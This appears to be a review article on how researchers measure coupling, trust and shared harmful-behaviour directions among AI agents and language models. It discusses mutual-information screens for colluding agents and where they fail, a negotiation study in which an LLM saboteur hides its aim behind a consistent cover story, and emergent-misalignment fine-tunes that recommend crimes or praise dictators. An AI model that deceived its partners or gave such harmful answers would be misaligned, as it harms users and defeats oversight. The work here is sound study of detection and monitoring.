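The experiment shows well how shared inputs can create false groups, but it can't support the further claim about genuine coupling. The agents' weights were fixed during the measurement, so with independent inputs their true mutual information was exactly 0, as it would be for two copies of the same network. The measured R of 1.01 was essentially one noise floor divided by another. Under these conditions, even agents that had trained together for years would give the same result if they received nothing from one another during the measurement.

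The two kinds of agents and two kinds of inputs make four possible combinations.

| Agents | Independent inputs | Inputs with something in common |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | No groups (R = 1.01) | Groups appear |
| Trained together | Not reported | Groups appear |

In the three reported combinations, groups appear whenever the agents' inputs have something in common, whether or not the agents trained together. The missing combination would be the most informative, because any groups found there would have to come from agents passing information to one another during the episodes.

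Berg and colleagues call the groups found by clustering actions a false alarm, which is fair if the goal is to find out which agents have interacted. But if four agents were about to approve the same fraudulent payment, someone monitoring them would presumably want to know, even if each had learned to do so separately.

### Targets as a common input

Among the twelve agents that trained together, members of each group shared a target, which could explain the groups by itself. Suppose a target has four equally likely values and each agent's hidden state records it perfectly. Any two members of the group would then share 2 bits of information, even if they had never affected each other. Partners share a second target, which would explain why they were more strongly coupled than other members of their group. The agents also don't need to exchange information to earn the rewards. As Berg and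 colleagues describe them, a group could earn the full reward by always choosing the same action, whatever the target.

It would therefore help to know what the method finds in untrained networks, which Berg and colleagues don't report. A network with random weights still responds to its inputs, so members of a group might be noticeably coupled even before training.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found an example of this with CKA. They made two scrambled networks by adding random noise to every weight of a trained vision network, then compared the scrambled networks' first layers on the same 20 images. The CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version trained further on similar images. They then removed the part of each network's similarity pattern that was predictable from the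 similarities between the raw images. The scrambled pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, which reversed the order. The small number of images probably inflated the original scores as well, but the reversal suggests that the inputs had a large effect on them.

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with people. Burgess (2013), in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, took brain recordings made separately from different people under the same conditions, and analysed them as if the people had been together. Several standard measures found coupling between them. Burgess points out that the recordings really were similar, so a stricter significance test could not remove these errors. He distinguishes reciprocal synchronisation, in which two systems influence each other, from induced synchronisation, in which both respond to something outside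 them. The shared targets would produce the induced kind.

Researchers could check for this in the twelve agents by comparing only episodes with the same targets. Formally, this is conditional mutual information,

I(H₁; H₂ | T) = Σ p(t) I(H₁; H₂ | T = t),

where H₁ and H₂ are the two hidden states and T stands for the targets. In the example with four target values, it would be 0, because neither hidden state reveals anything about the other once the target is known. Any mutual information that remained after correction for the noise floor would need another explanation.

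Another control would use artificial pairs, as Wang and colleagues did for word choice and as *Analytical pipeline optimisation in developmental fNIRS hyperscanning data* describes for brain recordings. Berg and colleagues trained their agents with five seeds, so they could form groups of agents from different training runs and give them the same targets. If these groups were as tightly coupled as the real ones, the coupling would not be a result of the agents training together.

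An even simpler check in the swap experiment would be to exchange the targets of agents 2 and 4 without any further training. If their mutual information immediately shifted to their new groups, the reorganisation would not be evidence that the agents had adapted to new partners.

The agents' shared history would still matter, because during training each agent's actions affected its partners' rewards, and so eventually their weights. But mutual information measured after training doesn't isolate that influence.

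Agents can exchange messages without influencing one another. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play simple games in which they could send messages, and found agents whose messages contained information about their own next actions but had no effect on the other player. They recommend testing influence by intervention. In the twelve-agent game, that would mean changing one agent's action or message and looking for an effect on its partners in the same episode. If the agents can't observe one another during an episode, there will be no effect, even if the method groups them together.

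### Four names in one language model

Berg and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million parameters. They gave a single copy of the model short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and treated its hidden states at the four names as if they belonged to four separate agents. Each condition used 200 variants of the text, with five random seeds. They assigned the names to roles at random and, in texts with two teams, also varied which team came first.

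| Text | Split | R for that split |
|---|---|---|
| Two named teams | Matched the teams in 5 of 5 seeds | 1.086 |
| One team of four | Matched the same division in 1 of 5 | 1.004 |
| Two teams implied by who works with whom | Matched the implied teams in 5 of 5 | 1.075 |
| All four work together, with no team named | Matched the division into two teams in 0 of 5 | 1.009 |
| Named teams that conflict with who works with whom | Matched the named teams in 5 of 5 | 1.15 |
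| The same working pattern with no teams named | Matched the working pattern in 5 of 5 | 1.19 |

When the text described a reassignment to new teams, the split matched the new teams in all five seeds. The total mutual information was similar whether the named teams agreed with the working pattern (3.59), conflicted with it (3.49) or were absent (3.81), even though the split differed in the last case.

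The differences in coupling were small. With two named teams, mutual information was only about 9% higher within teams than across them, although Berg and colleagues give R for this comparison as 1.16 elsewhere in the article. They acknowledge that their strong statistical results reflect consistency across seeds more than a large difference in coupling. Much of the coupling in the one-team condition may also be noise. It averaged 0.19 per pair, and with 200 texts and 8 bins, noise alone is expected to produce 0.12 nats. That is about two thirds of the average if the article's figures are in nats, and nearly all of it if they are in bits.

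All four hidden states come from the same text, so by the standard used for the separately trained agents, this whole test uses shared input. The model processes text from left to right, so if a sentence names Alice and then Bob as teammates, the hidden state at Alice's name can't contain the fact that Bob is her teammate. Teammates also tend to appear close together, after much the same words. Changing which team comes first leaves teammates next to each other, so part of the coupling may reflect the layout of the text. Texts that mentioned teammates in separate sentences would help to rule this out.

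Word order might explain why the split followed the named teams rather than the working pattern. If the texts named the teams before describing who worked with whom, and the researchers recorded each hidden state at a name's first appearance, the model could not yet have processed that description. Whatever the explanation, the result is a problem for monitoring, because the people who deploy a group of agents usually know which teams they assigned and would use such a method to find collaboration that departs from those assignments.

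Berg and colleagues note that this part of the work used one small model, one layer and texts built from templates, and that positions in a text are not interacting agents. They call for tests on groups of language models that exchange messages. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* studies such groups in a simple guessing game and tries to separate spurious coupling over time from coupling that helps the group perform.

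### Dependence that no pair reveals

The method can also miss coupling that appears only among three or more agents. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each toss a fair coin, and agent 3 records whether the two results differ. Any one agent's state reveals nothing about either of the others, so all three links have weight 0. Yet any two of the states determine the third. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which applies to any graph built from pairs.

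Mutual information alone can't show why agents are coupled, so they recommend using the method to screen for groups that deserve closer investigation, not to detect collusion or intent on its own. Many agents share instructions, documents and tools, so a screen that ignored common input would probably flag the members of every ordinary team. A useful screen would need to estimate how much coupling those shared inputs produce and flag only the excess.

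## Trust weights that agents assign to one another

A trust weight sets how much one agent relies on another's messages, beliefs or actions. The system uses these weights as it runs, whereas a researcher computes mutual information from outside the system. In a group of n agents, the weights form an n × n trust matrix, where the entry in row i and column j sets how much agent i relies on agent j. Two agents can rely on each other to different degrees, while mutual information is the same in both directions.

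Trust weights are directed, unlike similarity scores such as CKA, which are the same whichever network comes first. A junior doctor, for example, may rely heavily on a consultant who hardly listens in return. Changing a trust weight can also change what an agent does next, whereas a CKA score is a measurement that has no effect on the agents' behaviour.

### Averaging one another's beliefs

The statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of trust in 1974. Each agent holds a belief in the form of a number, such as the probability of rain. In every round, it replaces that number with a weighted average of everyone's numbers, including its own:

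b(t + 1) = W b(t),

where b(t) lists the beliefs in round t and W is the trust matrix. No weight is negative, and each row adds up to 1.

Suppose agent 1 gives a weight of 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to agent 2, while agent 2 gives 0.4 to agent 1 and 0.6 to itself. Agent 1 starts with a belief of 0 and agent 2 with a belief of 1. After one round, agent 1's belief is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and agent 2's is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

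| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.444 | 0.027 |

The difference between the two agents' beliefs shrinks to 30% of its previous size in every round. The weighted average of their beliefs, with weight 4/7 on agent 1's and 3/7 on agent 2's, stays at 3/7, so both agents converge to 3/7, or about 0.43.

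These weights produce agreement rather than detect it. The same matrix would move starting beliefs of 1 and 0 to 4/7 and leave starting beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 unchanged, so the matrix alone doesn't show whether the agents agreed at the start.

Some matrices never produce agreement. If agent 1 listens only to agents 2 and 3, and they listen only to agent 1, the two sides can swap beliefs forever. Other matrices let one agent decide the outcome. If agent 1 listens only to itself and agent 2 gives it a weight of 0.1, agent 2 still ends up with agent 1's belief, because the difference shrinks by a tenth in every round.

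Nor does agreement imply accuracy. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analysed a model in which each belief comes with a degree of confidence, and a trust weight below 1 discounts the confidence that another agent claims. The weights in a row need not add up to 1. In their main example, one AI system exchanges beliefs with N − 1 people, who all keep making honest but noisy measurements of some quantity. The AI trusts each person to degree λ₁, and each person trusts the AI to degree λ₂. If

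(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1,

the group becomes confident of a false value. With 100 people, weights of 0.11 in both directions are enough.

This happens because each person's evidence goes to the AI and comes back looking like new evidence. Above the threshold, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while fresh measurements only add up steadily, so errors in the earliest measurements decide the result. Qiu and colleagues assume in their model that nobody corrects for the repetition, and they note that fact-checking and independent sources of knowledge would counteract it.

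### Trust that follows helpful actions

In the models above the weights stay fixed, but many systems update them with experience. A common rule is

new trust = r × old trust + (1 − r) × signal,

where r is the share of old trust that the agent retains and the signal runs from 0 for bad conduct to 1 for good. With an old trust of 0.5, a retention of 0.8 and a signal of 1, the new trust is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Ten good signals in a row would raise it from 0.5 to 0.95, and one bad signal after that would lower it to 0.76. Everything then depends on what counts as good conduct.

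*Trust-MARL* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to simulated automated cars that share a motorway with human drivers and must handle vehicles merging from a slip road. The cars learn by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. Car i's signal about vehicle j is 1 if j's action "contributes to agent i achieving its goal" and 0 otherwise. Trust starts at 0.5 and the retention is 0.4. The car cooperates, for instance by yielding or opening a gap, when its trust is 0.4 or more, and drives defensively otherwise.

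With these settings, the other vehicle's latest action alone decides whether the car cooperates. One helpful action raises trust to at least 0.6 from any starting point, and one unhelpful action lowers it below 0.4 unless it was exactly 1. The longer history affects only the strength of the cooperation, through the car's reward:

reward = (1 − λ) × own reward + λ × neighbours' reward, with λ = (trust − 0.4) / 0.6,

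where λ cannot go below 0 or above 1. The neighbours' reward is a trust-weighted average of how safely, smoothly and quickly they are travelling. At a trust of 0.8, λ is two thirds, so most of the car's reward depends on how well its neighbours do. Nothing requires the neighbours to return the favour. Pan and colleagues describe trust as a belief about another vehicle's cooperative intention, but their update checks only whether its action happened to help.

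In the heaviest traffic, with every vehicle automated, the system using trust weights had a collision rate of 2.5%, compared with 5.2% for cars following fixed rules, but the two systems differ in much more than trust. Pan and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed, but the results are hard to interpret. Their table is labelled as showing percentage reductions in collisions, travel time and jerkiness, yet the full system has the smallest figure in every column (1.2 for collisions, against 1.5 without trust). Adding trust made the cars worse if these figures are reductions, but helped a little if they are the levels that remained.

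### Trust that follows consistent forecasts

Renganathan, Mondal and Tsourdos (2025), in *Predictive & Trust-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, designed agents that regularly send their neighbours a forecast of their own future states. Each agent compares a neighbour's new forecast with the one that the same neighbour sent a step earlier. If the two differ by no more than a tolerance ε at some future moment, that moment counts towards trust, with slightly less weight the further ahead it lies. Trust is the average over the moments that both forecasts cover:

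trust = (1/m) Σ βˢ × [1 if |new forecast − old forecast| ≤ ε, otherwise 0],

where m is the number of moments, s counts steps ahead from 0, and β is slightly below 1.

Suppose a neighbour's old forecast for the next three moments was 10, 12 and 14, and its new forecast is 11, 12 and 19. With a tolerance of 3 and a β of 0.99, only the first two moments count, so trust is (1 + 0.99) / 3, or 0.66. The agent keeps a running average of its trust in each neighbour. To weight a neighbour's forecast for a given moment, it multiplies this average by that moment's term in the sum, so the third moment here gets a weight of 0. It then rescales the weights and uses them to move its own forecast towards its neighbours', much as in DeGroot's model.

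The article also describes a trustworthy neighbour as one that stays close to the agent judging it, but the formula does not include the judging agent's state. A neighbour can therefore move steadily in the opposite direction and receive full trust, as long as it consistently forecasts that movement.

In simulations with 20 agents, Renganathan and colleagues had five of them move at random for 200 steps. The others lost trust in them and still reached agreement. They report the same result for agents that held their positions, which is more surprising because the trust formula explains only a brief drop in trust, when such an agent abandons its earlier forecasts. After that, an agent that always forecasts the same value and keeps to it is consistent, so it should regain full trust. Their proof of convergence also assumes that any two agents trust each other equally (a symmetric weight matrix),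 which the formula doesn't guarantee.

### Trust that follows resemblance

Alpay, Alpay and Kilictas (2025), in *Reconstructing Trust Embeddings from Siamese Trust Scores*, come closest to using representational similarity as trust. An embedding is a list of numbers that encodes something, in this case a device's behaviour. Their trust score is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

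trust = ½ (1 + cos(trusted embedding, observed embedding)).

The first embedding is a baseline from when the device was known to be trustworthy, and the second describes the same device's present behaviour. The score therefore measures how closely a device resembles its own past, not whether two devices are alike.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether such a score works. Each of its 20 simulated devices has a random baseline of 128 numbers and is randomly labelled trustworthy or untrustworthy. The observed embedding is the baseline plus a little noise, whatever the label, so the score contains no information about trustworthiness. The scores that Alpay and colleagues list are all about 0.998, as expected from that much noise, so all the listed devices exceed the 0.5 cut-off and count as trustworthy. The accuracy is 0.60 at all five stages of the test, which is presumably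 the share of devices labelled trustworthy.

### Weights that agents learn from reward

In the systems so far, a designer chose what trust should respond to. Reinforcement-learning researchers often leave this to training, using attention, a method for computing weights that language models also use. In *TarMAC* (2018), each message has a content vector vⱼ and a short signature kⱼ. The receiver computes a query vector qᵢ from its own hidden state, and gives more weight to messages whose signatures match the query:

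αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ).

The receiver then multiplies the contents of each message by its weight and adds the results to get a combined message mᵢ. With two senders whose dot products are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an alternative, CommNet, in which the receiver takes a plain average of the messages.

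A dot product measures resemblance, so the weight might look like a similarity score. However, queries and signatures come from hidden states through two separately learned matrices, W_q and W_k. Leaving out constants,

qᵢ · kⱼ = hᵢᵀ (W_qᵀ W_k) hⱼ,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two hidden states. Training can make the matrix in brackets almost anything. If it is the negative of the identity matrix, the receiver gives least weight to the senders whose hidden states are most like its own. This would make sense for a search robot, since another robot looking at the same room has nothing new to report.

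What the weights are optimised for follows from how training changes them. Write sᵢⱼ for the dot product and J for the expected reward. Then

∂J/∂sᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ (vⱼ − mᵢ) · ∂J/∂mᵢ.

The first factor is the current weight. The rest is positive when moving the combined message towards sender j's content would raise the expected reward. Training therefore raises the weight on messages that help the receiver choose actions that increase J, but the formula has no term for whether the sender is honest or shares the receiver's goal. In the usual cooperative setting, the question of differing goals rarely comes up because the whole team shares one reward. Training assumes this common goal, so the resulting weights aren't evidence for it.

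*Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later system, MAGIC, that uses attention both to choose which agents communicate at each step and to combine their messages. In *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the training signal passes back through the receivers' networks to the sender, so the sender learns to produce messages that its receivers can use. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) hypothesizes that messages trained this way carry too little information, so it also trains each agent's messages to help predict that agent's next observation. The overview *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the general aim as attending to the peers whose information is most likely to improve performance or reduce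 uncertainty.

A learned weight can also matter less than it seems. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) compared attention with plain averaging in simulated battles from the video game StarCraft II. In the hardest battle, agents using attention won more often. In two others, they won more often when agents passed messages on only once, but agents using averaging did about as well when messages were passed on repeatedly. If equal weights would work just as well, a high learned weight is weak evidence of how much the team depends on that sender.

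### A negotiation with a hidden saboteur

Language models can also judge for themselves whom to trust. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over projects such as a drone service. Each project has five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. Each agent has private scores for the options and a minimum total score it should accept. The agents take turns proposing deals, and a deal passes if at least four of the five accept it, counting the proposer. If no deal passes within 15 rounds, the game ends without one.

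Four agents are honest, and some of them are hard bargainers that hold out for more than their minimum. The fifth, a saboteur, secretly aims for no deal, but has a plausible public identity and instructions to keep its explanations consistent with that identity. In every game, between 7 and 10 of the possible deals meet the minimum of all four honest agents, so they can always succeed without the saboteur.

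The same five agents play 20 games in a row, and the researchers ran ten such series for each condition. After a game, each agent rates the others in one of three ways:

- It counts good and bad observations about each agent, and a standard formula called the beta reputation system turns the counts into trust. With g good and b bad observations, after discounting older ones, trust is (g + 1) / (g + b + 2).
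- It scores each agent on five set measures, such as how often that agent's rejections sank a deal.
- It chooses its own criteria.

The last two methods use the smoothed update above, with a retention of 0.7. Trust scores start at 0.5 and are the only thing agents carry from one game to the next.

Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth game, in the main setting with two hard bargainers, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments. The best method depended on the model. Over the whole series, when agents could choose their own criteria, Gemini agents identified the saboteur about 98% of the time, but Grok agents only 75% to 89%. The set measures worked much better for Grok than for Gemini. The reputation formula was never the best for either model, but it stayed above 89% throughout.

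### Knowing whom to trust without reaching a deal

Judging the saboteur accurately did not by itself lead to more deals. When agents received their trust scores without instructions for using them, no condition had significantly more deals than agents without scores. Adding instructions on how to use trust in proposals and votes raised Grok's agreement rate by 9 to 23 percentage points compared with having no scores. The instructions made little difference for Gemini, although its trust scores were more accurate than Grok's when it chose its own criteria.

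Sarker and colleagues call the unused potential the trust–agreement gap. It is the highest agreement rate that a model could reach with its existing trust scores, under the best possible instructions, minus the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can test every instruction, but any instruction that does better gives a minimum for the gap. They therefore took the scores that Grok had formed without advice, gave them to agents that did have advice, and ran the games again. These are the agreement rates in the setting with one hard bargainer:

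| How agents rated one another | Scores, no advice | Same scores, with advice | New scores formed with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation formula | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Set measures | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

The gap here is at least 16.5 to 30.5 points, and nearly all the improvement came from using the same scores differently. The largest gap is partly due to a low starting point, since Grok reached 45.5% with no scores. In the setting with two hard bargainers, the same comparison gave gains of only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance.

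The content of the scores also mattered. With the same advice but every score fixed at 0.5, Grok reached 49.0% in the setting with one hard bargainer, and 55.5% with random scores. So some of the improvement over no scores might come from the advice alone, though the gains with fixed and random scores could be due to chance.

An agent can recognise a saboteur and still lose the deal because of the voting rule. A deal survives one rejection but not two, and the saboteur can be expected to reject it, so every other agent has a veto. A hard bargainer that holds out for better terms will then sink the deal. In games with two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of the failed Gemini games in which agents had trust scores, and in up to 48% of Grok's. The agent that held out usually ranked the saboteur lowest, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive. Some agents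 reasoned instead that the saboteur's rejection meant the deal would fail however they voted.

With advice, Grok's hard bargainers argued more often that the saboteur would keep blocking and that they should settle. Proposers also designed more deals to pass without the saboteur's vote. These deals left the honest agents better off. In the setting with one hard bargainer, their average gain above their minimums was 43% to 45% higher under Grok's best conditions than with no scores.

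Not every model had this difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a deal in 94.5% of games in the main setting without any trust scores, and it hardly ever did so by accepting less than its minimum. Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini and Grok because those models had more room to improve.

### High trust in an agent with other aims

Each kind of weight captures something about the trusted agent, and in each case an agent with different aims could have it too.

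| What raises the weight | What it captures | An agent with different aims that could earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful actions | Usefulness to the truster | A driver who changes lanes to overtake and happens to leave a gap |
| Consistent forecasts | Predictability | A drone that announces a route away from the group and keeps to it |
| Cosine with a baseline | Resemblance to its own past | A device that someone tampered with before recording the baseline |
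| Reward during training | Usefulness of its messages | An explorer whose messages tell a chaser where it is |
| A language model's judgement | Apparent reliability | A saboteur with a consistent cover story |

The last case occurred in the negotiations, when Grok chose its own criteria and had no advice. Its honest agents ended with an average trust of 0.62 in the saboteur, up from 0.5 at the start. They trusted one another more, at about 0.87, so most of them still ranked the saboteur last. But an agent that saw only the 0.62 might well have treated the saboteur as a partner.

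The criteria agents used may explain this. Grok gave about half the weight in its assessments to whether an agent acted consistently with its stated priorities, while no model gave obstruction more than 3.3%. The saboteur had instructions to keep its public explanations consistent, so it was doing what the honest agents rewarded most. Some saboteurs also did this better than others. When agents chose their own criteria, they identified a Gemini saboteur in 97% to 99% of assessments and a Grok saboteur in 89% to 96%.

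Low trust can be just as misleading about an agent's aims. When Gemini used the five set measures, only 27% to 30% of its votes on proposals from agents it distrusted were on the saboteur's proposals. Most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers, which wanted a deal but kept rejecting early offers.

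## Comparing the directions that encode harmful behaviour in different models

None of the measures so far isolates the part of a hidden state that relates to values. To compare models more narrowly, researchers who study harmful behaviour have looked for a direction that separates a language model's harmful answers from its harmless ones, and then compared that direction between models.

### Emergent misalignment

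Much of this work builds on a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. This effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means harmful behaviour, not low representational similarity.

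*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

How often emergent misalignment occurs depends on the questions and the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found harmful answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a set of 48. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and found almost no change in Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because the fine-tuning method has less effect on its architecture.

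### Extracting a direction

To find a direction, researchers have a model answer many questions and have a judge model sort the answers into harmful and harmless. They average the hidden states in each group at one layer, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

d = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / ‖harmful mean − harmless mean‖.

Anything the two groups of answers have in common cancels out, leaving d with every average difference between them. If the harmful answers also tend to be blunter, or are more often about money, d will partly reflect those differences too.

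There are two ways to test whether d affects behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of d to the model's hidden states as it generates text. Ablation removes d from the hidden states, as Zhang, Phi and colleagues did with the chaser's shared dimensions.

Directions from these models can be compared by their cosine because the models are all fine-tunes of one base model. They are usually made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, so each neuron still has roughly the same function in every version. A cosine between directions from two separately trained networks would be meaningless, because their neurons don't correspond.

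Random directions have cosines very close to 0, which makes them too easy a baseline to beat for models with a common ancestor. Nadaf built a stricter baseline from random LoRA corrections and measured how closely fine-tuning moved models' hidden states in the same direction. Three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice, scored 0.90, compared with 0.11 for the random corrections.

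### Six fine-tunes of one model

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, asked whether models that behave harmfully also describe themselves as harmful. They fine-tuned six copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, three on the medical, financial and sports advice, and the others on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice.

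Each model answered each of 350 questions ten times. The questions covered subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous activities, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. In a separate test, each model read descriptions of two AI systems, one plainly harmful and one plainly harmless, and chose the one it more closely resembled.

| Training data | Chose the harmful description | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten |
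|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first three coherent-persona models and the others inverted-persona models. The same split appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, where the coherent-persona models chose the harmful description in 76% to 95% of cases and the inverted-persona models in 1% to 14%. The inverted-persona models still rated themselves as somewhat misaligned. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they gave themselves 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen model.

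Another test asked each model which of two answers it was more likely to give, its own or a substitute. The financial model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time, while the insecure-code model picked its own only 14% of the time. The test doesn't reliably measure recognition, because harmful answers were always paired with harmless substitutes, and harmless answers with harmful ones. A model that always picked the more harmful option would score 100% on its harmful answers and 0% on its harmless ones.

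Weckauff and colleagues then extracted two directions from each model at every eighth layer. The harm direction separates answers that scored 3 or more from the rest. The self-assessment direction separates responses in which the model rated itself misaligned from those in which it rated itself aligned. They compared these within each model,

cos(d_harm, d_self),

and between models i and j,

cos(d_harm,i , d_harm,j) and cos(d_self,i , d_self,j),

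averaging the comparisons between models over layers.

The harm directions of the three coherent models had cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 with one another, and those of the legal and security models had a cosine of 0.81. But the medical model's harm direction was also close to those of the legal and security models, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.72. The medical model nearly always chose the harmful description and the other two never did, so models with similar harm directions can describe themselves in opposite ways. The cosines between self-assessment directions varied more, from 0.13 for the financial and insecure-code models to 0.89 for the legal and security models.

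Within every model, the harm and self-assessment directions were nearly perpendicular. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that this may explain why behaviour and self-description don't match in some models. However, the directions were also nearly perpendicular in the three models whose behaviour and self-description did match, so this can't explain the difference between the groups. The harm direction also comes from answers to questions, while the self-assessment direction comes largely from ratings and choices between labels, so the self-assessment direction may encode little more than which label the model has just written.

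A similar problem affects the harm direction. Weckauff and colleagues averaged hidden states over the answer, and any language model has to represent the text it is writing. The original Qwen model might show much the same direction just from reading the answers. Running it on all six models' answers would show how much of the cosine similarity of 0.81 comes from the harmful text and how much from anything the models learned in fine-tuning.

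They also trained linear classifiers to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using the models' hidden states. A classifier trained on one model worked better than chance on every other model. Since all the models answered the same 350 questions, a classifier could do this partly by learning which questions tend to get harmful answers. Testing it on new questions would rule that out.

### Removing one model's direction from another

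Weckauff and colleagues did not steer or ablate along their directions, so their cosines don't show whether the directions affect behaviour. Other work suggests that one can't assume they do. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a simple task, and tested whether a vector extracted with one prompt wording worked with another. The correlation between the vectors' cosine and successful transfer ranged from −0.20 to 0.13 across models.

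In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing a direction from several models. As Nadaf summarises their results, they compared fine-tunes of one base model and found cosines above 0.8 between the models' directions for harmful behaviour in all but four layers. Removing one model's layer-24 direction at every layer cut its rate of harmful answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it only at layer 24 cut the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data with other LoRA settings eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

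Soligo and colleagues extracted their direction from a model that was already misaligned. Nadaf instead looked for a similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful, and recorded how the hidden states differed. This gave four directions for each of four subjects, and the directions overlapped far more between subjects than random ones would.

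Nadaf then tested these directions by removing them and by adding them. Without either change, fine-tuning on bad advice led to harmful answers 27.7% of the time. Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0%, while removing random directions gave a rate of 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model raised its rate from 0% to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random vector had no effect.

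The removal also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice about the subject it was being trained on. It may therefore have removed the model's ability to portray a bad character at all, as Nadaf acknowledges. Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of its misalignment, so by then much of the behaviour did not depend on them.

Fine-tunes also seem to resemble each other in the parts of the network that produce the harmful behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, made medical, financial and sports fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how far each pushed the original model's hidden states along the fine-tuned model's harm direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. Random rankings would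 produce about 0.001 such heads on average.

Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output cut the share of harmful answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random sets of heads from the same layers had much less effect. Haseeb and Tahir also copied the output of the three common heads from one fine-tune into another. This restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers. These tests used only nine prompts, and Haseeb and Tahir derived the directions entirely from the medical model's answers.

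### Training data that breaks the transfer

The harmful financial, medical and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the common direction depends on this advice-seeking format. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B on several datasets, some of which they rewrote as programming tasks with the same content. One dataset contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and no dangerous advice, but it can also cause emergent misalignment.

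| Base model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

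Rewriting the medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46, although the content was the same. The directions for medical advice and musical taste had a cosine of 0.80, although the two have little content in common. The direction therefore seems to depend heavily on the form of the training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a similar pattern in behaviour, with misalignment varying less with a prompt's subject than with the task it set, such as tutoring or criticism.

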